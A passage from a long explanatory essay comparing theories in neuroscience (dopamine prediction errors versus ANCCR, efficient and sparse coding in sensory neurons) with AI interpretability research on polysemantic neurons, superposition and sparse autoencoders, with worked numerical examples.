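so V is 8. With the weights reversed, V is 2. If 5 drops then arrive, the first of these two neurons should fire less than usual and the second should fire more. Together, many neurons with different weights can represent how likely large and small rewards are.

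Dabney and colleagues tested this on recordings that Uchida's laboratory had already made in mice. The mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. The neurons fired less than usual after small amounts and more than usual after large ones, but they switched at different amounts. Those that switched at larger amounts also gave more weight to positive errors, as the theory requires. The researchers could roughly reconstruct from the neurons' activity how often the mice had received each amount. An idea from AI had again led researchers to look for a pattern in data they already had.

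### Looking back from the reward

Other findings fit the original theory less well. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine rises steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects, although under the theory there should be little error. The psychologist Samuel Gershman showed that the theory can account for this ramp if value increases steeply enough near the goal. In 2019, Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues found that many dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze responded to movement or to what the mice saw. Nathaniel Daw, a theorist who worked on the data, had expected the standard model to explain these responses. He and his colleagues have since proposed that each neuron signals errors about only some features of the situation, as The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* explains.

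Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed replacing the theory instead. In their model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), an animal looks back for a cause when something important happens, rather than constantly predicting what will come next. Dopamine signals that an event is important enough to prompt this search.

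*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives the calculation behind the model. Each cue leaves a memory trace that fades with time. The animal keeps track of the average strength of this trace when rewards arrive, M(reward), and of its average strength at all times, M(baseline). The link between cue and reward is

contingency = M(reward) − M(baseline)

If a tone's trace averages 0.8 when juice arrives and 0.1 overall, its contingency is 0.7. A constant hum has the same trace at every moment, so its contingency is zero even though it is present at every reward.

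Jeong and colleagues reported that ANCCR predicted dopamine release better than the standard model in 11 experiments. For instance, when mice kept getting sugar at unpredictable times, their dopamine response grew, whereas the standard model predicted it would shrink. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist who ran the same tests, told The Transmitter that TD models can explain most of these data and that Jeong and colleagues had ruled out one version of the theory rather than the whole class. Vijay Namboodiri, who led the work on ANCCR, agreed but said that no single version explains all the known results. He also worries that researchers can make the theory fit almost any data by choosing suitable inputs.

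### Rewards that arrive without warning

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment for which the two theories should make different predictions. Mice learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time. The experimenters then gave some of the mice extra water with no warning, on trials that had previously been blank. Other mice got the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it.

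Half of all rewards now followed odour A in both groups, so mice that only looked back from each reward should have reached the same conclusion about odour A. But only the mice that got the extra water without warning licked less in response to odour A. Their dopamine response to the odour also fell much more than the other group's.

TD learning can explain this because the response to a cue depends on how much the cue increases value. If water can come at any moment, the value just before odour A is already high, so the odour adds less. When odour C signals the extra water, that water is always at least a few seconds away, so the value before odour A is lower.

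But not every TD model reproduced the results. One that kept no track of time between trials predicted no change in either group, and one with perfect timing predicted a similar fall in both. The best model assumed that the mice were unsure whether the next trial was about to begin. Namboodiri objects to this kind of choice. Qian and colleagues partly answered him by using TD errors to train small artificial networks only on the sequence of odours and rewards. The networks reproduced the results and developed a similar internal description of the waiting time, which nobody had built into them.

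*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends ANCCR by suggesting that the mice may have treated the odours as partly interchangeable. In the group with odour C, some odour preceded every reward, so a general link between odours and water would have survived and protected the response to odour A. This explanation is plausible, but it rescues the model by adding an assumption about how mice represent the task.

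### Where the dispute stands

A newer result is harder for standard TD models to explain. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and another waited 600. The first group needed an average of 94 trials to learn and the second 8.8, so both learned after roughly the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. In two other groups, which waited 30 and 300 seconds, the number of trials also differed about tenfold.

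The standard theory allows α to have any value, so it doesn't predict that learning per trial should grow in proportion to the time between rewards. A theorist could make α proportional to that time, but would need a reason for doing so. Burke and colleagues in Namboodiri's laboratory show that ANCCR produces this relationship because rewards trigger its learning.

Other studies suggest that dopamine carries several kinds of error. In Dudhabhate and Costa's view, the strongest challenges come from experiments in which dopamine contributes to learning without any reward, since a signal about value alone could not do this. According to Technology Networks' *Dopamine Encodes Direction Errors To Steer Behavior*, dopamine in the mouse striatum also rises when the animal moves towards a goal and falls when it moves away, separately from the value signal. In songbirds, dopamine signals mistakes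 in the bird's own song. These findings came partly from more complex experiments. Dudhabhate and Costa write that dopamine signals mostly fit a simple TD model when such a model can solve the task. Gao and Ganguli made a similar point about population activity.

Even the theory's defenders no longer accept its original form. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call it "probably too simple". The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* compares TD learning to the ideal gas law, which captures the main properties of gases even though no real gas obeys it exactly. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* argues that some findings are fundamentally inconsistent with existing versions of the theory, so adjusting it will not be enough.

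Infobae's *Dopamina bajo la lupa* (2026) reports that the debate was central to the Dopamine Society's annual meeting in Seville in April 2026. Geoffrey Schoenbaum, who organized the session on the future of the theory, said the theory was showing its age. Costa also thinks it is insufficient, but warned that anyone who challenges the dominant model has to be sure of getting it right. Two months later, Daw described the experiments on D1 neurons as support for the prediction-error model, while Namboodiri said they did not entirely rule out ANCCR.

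Both sides can say which results would count against them. Gershman told The Transmitter that he would drop the prediction-error theory at once if the evidence against it were strong enough. He considers the dispute healthy and thinks the real problems are in areas of neuroscience where researchers are not designing experiments to choose between models.

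## Efficient coding as an explanation of how sensory neurons respond

Efficient coding is the hypothesis that sensory neurons carry as much information as possible with limited resources, given the statistics of natural stimuli. Like the theory of dopamine, it grew out of work in another field. The American engineer Claude Shannon published information theory in 1948 to analyse telephone lines and other communication channels. The psychologist Fred Attneave applied it to perception in 1954, and the British physiologist Horace Barlow soon applied it to neurons.

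### Barlow's proposal

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) compared research on the senses to studying a wing without knowing that birds fly. A researcher could describe the feathers and muscles in detail and still not understand the wing. Barlow thought physiologists needed an idea of what sensory neurons do with the messages they receive, and he proposed that the neurons reduce redundancy in those messages while losing little information.

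Shannon measured the information in a message by how improbable the message is. If its probability is p, it carries −log₂ p bits, so a message with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, and redundancy is the fraction left unused:

redundancy = 1 − (information carried / capacity)

English text uses 26 letters and a space, so each character could carry up to about 4.75 bits (log₂ 27). But E is much more common than Z, and H often follows T. *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) cites Shannon's estimate that a character carries only about 1.4 bits, which makes English about 70% redundant.

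Barlow assumed that spikes are in limited supply, so an efficient code should use few spikes for common inputs and more for rare ones. In his example, neurons A and B send signals to neurons X and Y. The frequencies below are invented.

| Input | Frequency | Spikes in input | Output | Spikes in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 2 | none | 0 |
| A only | 15% | 1 | Y only | 1 |
| none | 10% | 0 | X only | 1 |
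| B only | 5% | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

The average falls from 1.6 spikes to 0.35, and no information is lost because each input produces a different output. Y fires when exactly one of A and B does, so an experimenter who studied its response to A alone would misunderstand it.

Natural images are highly redundant because neighbouring points usually belong to the same surface and have similar brightness. Atick reports that television engineers in the 1950s found redundancy of well over 90%. The eye also has a reason to compress its signals. According to *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, a human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells but only about a million axons in its optic nerve.

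### A fly neuron that uses its whole range

A single neuron can also waste capacity by using some of its response levels much more often than others. Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, studied this in neurons that receive signals from the light-sensitive cells in a fly's eye. These neurons respond to contrast, or how much brighter or darker a point is than its surroundings. A neuron that is too sensitive reaches its limit at moderately strong contrasts and can't distinguish stronger ones, while one that isn't sensitive enough responds almost identically to many weak contrasts.

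Suppose the cell has 20 distinguishable response levels and contrasts fall into four equally wide bands, with the following frequencies:

| Contrast | Frequency | Cumulative frequency | Levels with a straight-line response | Levels with a matched response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much darker | 10% | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| Slightly darker | 40% | 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Slightly brighter | 40% | 90% | 5 | 8 |
| Much brighter | 10% | 100% | 5 | 2 |

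With a straight-line response, the cell uses each level for the extreme bands 2% of the time and each level for the middle bands 8%, so it carries about 4.04 bits per response. With the matched response, it uses every level 5% of the time and carries log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, the most that 20 levels can carry.

The matched response follows the cumulative frequency. After the first band the cell has used 10% of its range, and after the second it has used 50%. With continuous contrasts, the best response to a contrast c is

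r(c) = r_max × P(c)

where r_max is the cell's largest response and P(c) is the proportion of natural contrasts that are no greater than c. The curve is steepest at the most common contrasts, so the cell distinguishes those best.

Laughlin measured contrasts in dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, calculated this curve, and compared it with how cells responded to sudden changes in light. The two matched closely, which is more impressive because the shape of the predicted curve came from the scenery rather than from recordings of the cells. Laughlin needed new data to test the theory, but much of it was about the fly's surroundings.

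### Why retinal cells compare a spot with its surroundings

Barlow's principle also helps to explain the centre-surround receptive fields of the retina. Suppose a row of light-sensitive cells reports these brightnesses across an edge:

10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50

If each cell in the next layer subtracts the average of the two neighbouring values from the middle one, the four cells that have both neighbours report

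0, −20, 20, 0

They respond only near the edge, where the brightness is hard to predict from the neighbours.

Around 1990, the physicists Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich worked out how far this subtraction should go. They treated an image as a mixture of striped patterns, from coarse to fine, with f for the number of stripes per degree of the visual field. David Field had found in 1987 that the strength of these patterns in natural scenes is roughly proportional to 1/f. To make the retina's outputs uncorrelated, the retina should therefore amplify each pattern in proportion to f, because

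f × (1/f) = 1

But the number of photons a cell catches varies randomly. If the average is 10,000, the count typically varies by about 100, or 1%, while if the average is four, it varies by about two, or 50%. This noise is about equally strong in coarse and fine patterns, but the image is weakest in its finest patterns, so a retina that amplified those most would mainly amplify noise. The best filter therefore amplifies finer patterns more strongly up to a certain fineness, and less and less beyond it.

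A centre-surround receptive field has this effect. In dim light, noise hides much coarser detail, so the cell should stop subtracting light from the surround and add up light over a wider area. Retinal cells change in this way as the light fades.

Atick compared the theory with measurements of how well people see stripes at different light levels and found good agreement. The calculation required values for the eye's optics and noise, but Atick used the same values at every light level. The theory matched individual retinal cells less closely, partly because it assumed that all cells have identical receptive fields.

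### Learning edges from photographs

In the visual cortex, cells called simple cells respond to edges and lines at a particular angle in a small part of the scene. Removing correlations between pairs of pixels does not explain these responses, because an edge involves a relationship among many pixels at once. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) showed that principal component analysis, which removes such correlations, produces patterns that spread across the whole image patch and mostly look nothing like these cells' receptive fields.

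Olshausen and Field proposed that the brain uses a sparse code, in which only a few of many available neurons are active for any image. They looked for the code that minimizes

E = Σ [I(x,y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I(x,y) | Brightness of the image at position (x,y) |
| φᵢ(x,y) | The i-th pattern in a learned set |
| aᵢ | How much of that pattern the code uses for this image, which stands for a neuron's activity |
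| S | A function that penalizes activity, such as S(x) = \|x\| |
| σ | A constant that sets the scale of the activity |
| λ | A constant that sets how much the penalty counts |

The first part of E is the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the real image and the sum of the patterns weighted by aᵢ, added up over all pixels. The second part is the penalty on activity. Suppose σ is 1, S(x) is |x|, and two codes describe an image equally well, one with activities of 3 and 4 and the other with 5 and 0. Both have a sum of squares of 25, but their penalties are proportional to 7 and 5, so E is lower for the code that uses one neuron.

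A program first found the best activities for each image, then slightly changed the patterns to reduce E over many images. Olshausen and Field tested it on artificial images made from known patterns, and it recovered those patterns. They then trained it on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest.

After the program had processed about 400,000 image patches, most of the 192 patterns it learned looked like short edges or bars at different positions, angles and sizes. They were typically 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for simple cells' receptive fields. Olshausen and Field had not programmed it to look for edges. They emerged because one edge-shaped pattern can describe what would otherwise take many pixels. But the result did not explain why some simple cells respond to only one direction of motion,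 or why later visual areas respond in more complex ways.

Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to look for features in AI networks, descend from this method. But the match with simple cells does not prove that the brain minimizes E. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) describes networks that learned edge-like and centre-surround filters when trained to reconstruct images despite added noise. These networks became sparse even though their training objective did not penalize activity.

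### What the theory predicted in advance

Physiologists discovered centre-surround receptive fields in the early 1950s and simple cells by the early 1960s, so later theories of both explained facts that were already known. The theories are still valuable because one principle accounts for several separate observations, as a theory in the strict sense should. But researchers who already know a result can choose assumptions that lead to it.

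In 1961, Barlow predicted that neurons would fire less in response to common stimuli, that their code would change with the probabilities of the stimuli, and that some would respond to complex features. The first and third predictions are weak tests of efficient coding. A neuron that simply tires would also respond less to common stimuli, and many theories of vision predict that some neurons detect complex features.

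The second prediction is more distinctive, and experimenters have confirmed it in flies. When they changed the range of speeds a fly saw, a motion-sensitive neuron rescaled its responses in the way that carried the most information about the new range.

### Which goal and which cost?

Laughlin's result, the theory's best-known quantitative success, may have a different explanation. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, reanalysed the fly data and found that maximizing information does not fit them best. The cells' responses fit better if the goal is to reconstruct the contrast with the smallest average value of

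|error|^(1/2)

By this measure, an error four times as large counts only twice as much.

Park and Pillow use a multiple-choice exam to show why a code's goal matters. Each question has four equally likely answers. One code always narrows them to two and carries 1 bit, but a student who uses it must guess between those two and gets 50% right. Another code identifies the correct answer 80% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three. It carries 0.96 bits, but any student would prefer it because it leads to a higher score.

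The new analysis still supports the idea that the fly's cells suit their surroundings, but it weakens the claim that they maximize information. It also gives researchers another number to adjust, the exponent, which is 1/2 here. If they choose its value after seeing the data, a good fit is weaker evidence than the success of Laughlin's original prediction.

Researchers also have to decide which stimuli count as natural, and *Neurophysiology goes wild* warns that this makes Barlow's hypothesis difficult to test. A neuron might look inefficient when tested with all the sounds in a forest but efficient when tested with the songs of the animal's own species.

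It is also uncertain what resource an efficient code should save. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) gave up much of his original emphasis on compression. The two human optic nerves have about 2 million axons, but the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons. The cortex probably has more capacity than the nerves but can't add information about the scene, so redundancy must increase between the nerves and the cortex. Barlow had once hoped to avoid this conclusion by assuming that most cortical neurons fire extremely rarely, which would limit their capacity. Later recordings from awake animals suggested that they fire too often for that.

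He also came to think that a compressed code would make learning harder. Ten on-or-off neurons can give each of 1,024 objects its own pattern of activity. But each neuron then fires for half of the objects, so no single neuron's activity shows how often one particular object appears. In a simple model, Barlow and a colleague found that reliably counting how often each object appears takes about as many neurons as there are objects, or around 1,000 instead of ten. He concluded that the best code depends on what the brain will use the information for.

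### Some information matters more

Maximizing information treats every bit as equally useful. Suppose a bird eats berries, and the darkest 2% are poisonous. A neuron with 50 response levels that followed Laughlin's rule would give all the poisonous shades a single level, because they are rare. The bird might do better with a neuron that distinguished many shades near the boundary between safe and poisonous, and few elsewhere. *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (2023) argues on similar grounds that sensory systems should serve an animal's goals instead of representing the world as accurately as possible.

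Barlow had considered this possibility in 1961. Under what he called the password hypothesis, some neurons detect only the stimuli that call for a particular response. Frogs snap at small moving objects and often flee from large ones, and Barlow thought that certain cells in their retinas might detect things worth snapping at. Such cells discard a lot of information that they would preserve if they only reduced redundancy.

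*Understanding Auditory Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields and Their Changes with Input Statistics* notes that higher visual areas lose a great deal of information about things outside the focus of attention, which efficient coding can't explain without considering the animal's task. Evolutionary history may also matter. *Probing Real Sensory Worlds of Receivers with Unsupervised Clustering* mentions, as a challenge to the theory, that matching neurons in two grasshopper species respond in much the same way to the songs of one species, even though those songs are irrelevant to the other.

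Theorists can repair efficient coding by giving more weight to information that matters to the animal. To keep the theory testable, they have to determine what matters from separate evidence, such as the animal's choices. If they infer it from the neural responses they are trying to explain, they can make almost any response look efficient.

### When a single neuron reveals the algorithm

Whittington and Dorrell ask whether limited energy and non-negative firing rates let researchers learn a brain's algorithm from the tuning of individual neurons.

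Their main example has two neurons that represent two independent variables, x and y, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. In an aligned code, each neuron represents one variable. In a mixed code, one neuron represents (x + y)/√2 and the other represents (x − y)/√2. Both codes carry the same information, and the neurons' activity varies by the same amount in both.

But these values are sometimes negative, so each neuron needs a constant baseline to keep its firing rate at zero or above. The lowest value is −1 in the aligned code and −2/√2, or about −1.41, in the mixed code, so the baselines must be 1 and about 1.41. The neurons in the mixed code therefore fire 41% more on average. If firing rates could be negative, neither code would need a baseline, and the two would be equally efficient as measured by squared activity.

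The advantage depends on which combinations of x and y occur. If both can be extreme at once, the possible combinations fill a square. If |x| + |y| is never more than 1, the square loses its corners and becomes a diamond.

| Combinations that occur | Baseline in the aligned code | Baseline in the mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1.41 |
| Diamond | 1 | 0.71 |

With the diamond, the mixed code uses less energy. Whittington and Dorrell therefore expect neurons to represent single variables only when the distribution is square enough. They use this condition to explain why grid cells' firing patterns sometimes shift towards rewards, which happens because the cells mix information about reward and position.

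Energy use can also affect which algorithm a network learns. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a network that must answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A third input gives the answer directly. The network reads this input with two neurons when its signal is strong, but when the signal is weak, it uses four neurons, one for each combination of the first two inputs. A researcher can tell which method the network uses from what its individual neurons respond to. The researchers who devised the task attributed the change to how quickly the network learns each method, but Whittington and Dorrell show that differences in energy use can produce it too.

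Individual neurons are therefore most informative when constraints favour representing variables in separate neurons and researchers know enough about the task to recognize those variables. These conditions don't always hold. In the prefrontal experiment described earlier, a population still carried details of the task after the experimenters excluded every neuron selective for them. Researchers also disagree about how much individual neurons reveal in language models.

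Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, where researchers can often say what an animal has to remember or work out. They think vision will need much more work, because researchers don't know its algorithm and often don't know its task.

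## Does complete access to AI networks produce understanding?

Interpretability researchers have complete access to AI networks. If missing data were the only obstacle, they should have learned quickly how these networks work. In 2021, Chris Olah urged them in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* to exploit their advantages over neuroscientists "as ruthlessly as possible". Five years later, they still disagree about whether individual neurons are the right thing to study.

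### What Olah expected from complete access

Olah's list of advantages includes a way to separate correlation from causation. A neuron that fires at photographs of dogs might respond to the whole head, to an ear, or to something that often appears near dogs. In feature visualization, a program starts with random noise and keeps adjusting the image to make the neuron fire more. If the finished image shows only an eye, the neuron probably detects eyes. Neuroscientists use a similar method in mice, called inception loops, but it optimizes the image for a model of the neuron. Olah points out that part of the image might therefore excite the model and not the real cell.

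Researchers can also edit networks precisely. In one game-playing network, they made the player blind to a particular enemy without harming its other abilities. Nick Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large part of an image network from scratch and put their version into the original. Replacing part of a network this way is a demanding test of understanding, like replacing a chip's adder with one built by hand.

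Progress was slower than complete access might suggest. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Olah has said that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### How two neurons could hold five features

*Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues, concluded that serious study would not reveal an understandable concept behind every neuron, because many neurons are polysemantic. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, these had no underlying feature in common, as far as anyone could tell.

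*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation, while superposition is one hypothesis that might explain it. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because it represents a concept the observer doesn't know. A comment on the post gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that becomes more active when a system warms up and also when two gases mix. Entropy increases in both cases, but an observer who had never heard of entropy would see two unrelated responses.

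To show how superposition could work, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* fits five concepts into two neurons. With one axis per neuron, the features can be five directions on a plane, 72° apart. Suppose the next layer checks for a feature by measuring how far the activity extends in its direction. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the measurements are:

| Feature checked | Measurement |
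|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | cos 72° = 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | cos 144° = −0.81 |

If only feature 1 is present, a layer that ignores anything up to 0.31 will correctly detect only that feature. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, each measures 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, measures 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The layer will then miss features 1 and 3 and detect feature 2, which is absent.

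The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is independently present in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 0.1% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present half the time. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, and a real layer has thousands of neurons, enough for a huge number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

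### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. Researchers record a layer's activations on a large amount of text, then train a second network to rewrite them using a few features from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations, the SAE calculates the strength of feature i as

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ·x is a weighted sum of the activations and bᵢ is a constant. It then tries to rebuild the activations:

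x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, m is the number of features in the dictionary, and c is a list of constants. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimize

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

This is nearly the same goal as in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, but the sparse autoencoder calculates the strengths in one step instead of searching for the best ones for each input. Researchers usually fix each direction's length at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty to almost nothing by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

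The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. Suppose only one feature is present, with a true strength of s. The SAE's estimate, f, is the value that minimizes (s − f)² + λf, which is s − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. If λ is 1, a strength of 5 becomes 4.5, and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. Some later SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

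Researchers must choose the dictionary's size, and they have no independent way to know how many features a network has.

### From 4,096 features to 34 million

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) trained SAEs on a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. The team judged that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. The features were much easier to interpret than the neurons, and some represented DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models seemed to be "engineering rather than science".

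This was the data-first view applied to AI. The team had a method that seemed to work and mainly needed to scale it up. In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers held that feature at a very high level, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

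Even these dictionaries were incomplete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. When OpenAI replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction, the model performed only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the compute.

Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely. In the small model, one dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, one of which responded to data that encodes readable text. The researchers learned something from the finer division, but they found no reason in it to stop at three features.

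### Why the dictionaries disappointed

By 2025, much of the optimism had gone. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how different teams made different maps of the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious passage, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. Even one team could get different maps. When Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs twice on the same activations, changing only the random starting values, only about 30% of the features in one large SAE appeared both times.

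The dictionaries also did poorly on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to use them to detect harmful requests. A linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, worked better, and the team gave SAEs a lower priority. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues found that asking a model to bring up a topic worked better than activating the matching feature.

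Other researchers trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Common summary scores, including how well a written description predicts when a feature is active, were similar to those for trained models. A random network has learned nothing, but its input is real text, which has a lot of structure. A feature that responds to one word can therefore come from the text alone. Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual scores don't show which ones. Untrained networks cause a similar problem in vision research, where they often predict brain responses fairly well.

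This episode counts against the view that more data and larger tools are enough. Researchers increased the number of features several thousandfold, but they lacked concepts, in particular a definition of a feature precise enough to determine which of two dictionaries was correct. The episode is weaker evidence about access in general, since researchers may have chosen the wrong tool.

### Ambitious and pragmatic researchers

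The disappointment led to a split over what interpretability should aim for. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he favoured a more modest goal, saying it would still help to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, provided other safety techniques filled the gaps.

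If the gaps were random, researchers with that level of understanding would notice a given concept about 81% of the times the model used it (0.9 × 0.9). But the gaps might not be random, because rare or hard-to-recognize concepts are easier to miss, and these may include the ones that matter most for safety.

Pragmatic researchers start with a practical task, such as detecting deception, and use the simplest method that works. This is close to putting prediction first, because they judge a method by its measured performance and don't require a full explanation. Ambitious researchers reply that only a much fuller explanation could reveal problems nobody thought to test for. Some of them have redesigned networks to make them easier to study, which neuroscientists can't do with an animal's brain. Researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so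 each neuron had few connections and some circuits were small enough to trace completely.

### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups returned to studying the neurons that SAEs were supposed to replace. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a language model's neurons describe its computation as sparsely as SAE features do. They traced circuits through the neurons and found that about 100 were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons handled separate steps, such as identifying the city's state.

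This removes one of the main reasons for training an SAE. Researchers who work with neurons study the network's own parts, so they don't have to worry about reconstruction errors.

In October 2026, Cammarata made a more sweeping argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, withdrawing the explanation of polysemantic neurons that he had helped to popularize. He had looked again at the pictures that excite the cat-and-car neuron and saw that a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have a pointed V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also fires at the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Cammarata said he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the network. He later clarified that the neuron still detects cats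 and cars, and that they share the V shape.

People can find something in common between almost any two things if they try. The V shape is more convincing than most such explanations because it also fits flames, foxes and rounded objects, which were not part of the original puzzle. The episode strongly supports the view that a lack of concepts can limit understanding, because researchers had been able to show this neuron any image they liked for years and the explanation needed no new kind of measurement.

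Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr" but also to some base64 text and some Bengali. When he decoded the base64 and translated the Bengali, both contained "pr" words.

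Cammarata also tested superposition by retraining InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the retrained network's last layer were. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, smaller networks should have more neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, he found instead that neurons in smaller networks represented broader categories, such as cars in general rather than a particular kind of car.

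However, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the same network and found curve detectors that researchers had missed when they studied neurons one at a time. The SAEs also separated some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

### Why 90% cannot be compared with 1.7%

Cammarata's most widely repeated result comes from Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main function, that about 7% have two related functions, and that he can't yet explain 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, were interpretable.

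The word "pole" matters here. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = gate × up

The gate and the other number each come from their own weighted sum of the inputs. The gate is usually near zero or positive, while the other number can be positive or negative. The neuron multiplies the two to get a, then adds a × w to the model's running total, where w is a fixed direction. It can therefore push the total along w or the opposite way, and Cammarata counts these as two separate poles. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated.

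The studies also used different standards. In the 2023 study, one AI program described each neuron, and another used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word. A neuron with a single job could still fail this test if the description was vague or the second program predicted poorly. A pole passes the new audit if it has one main job, even if it also has small related offshoots, as is often the case.

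According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

| Study | Network | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons among all 307,200 whose activity a written description predicted well | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons in a sample of 500 with one main meaning | about 70% |
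| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points, and the network did not change between the first two rows, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes and what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Considering only strong activations in the sets he examined most closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

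### Nanda's objections and the replies

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a more technical study that partly answers this, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. To test the descriptions, they had a second model read only a neuron's description and predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, which it did with 95% accuracy. This was a fairly easy test, because the comparison passages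 were random text, which seldom resembles the text that makes a particular neuron fire.

In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents also wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads). These tests do not depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as one concept.

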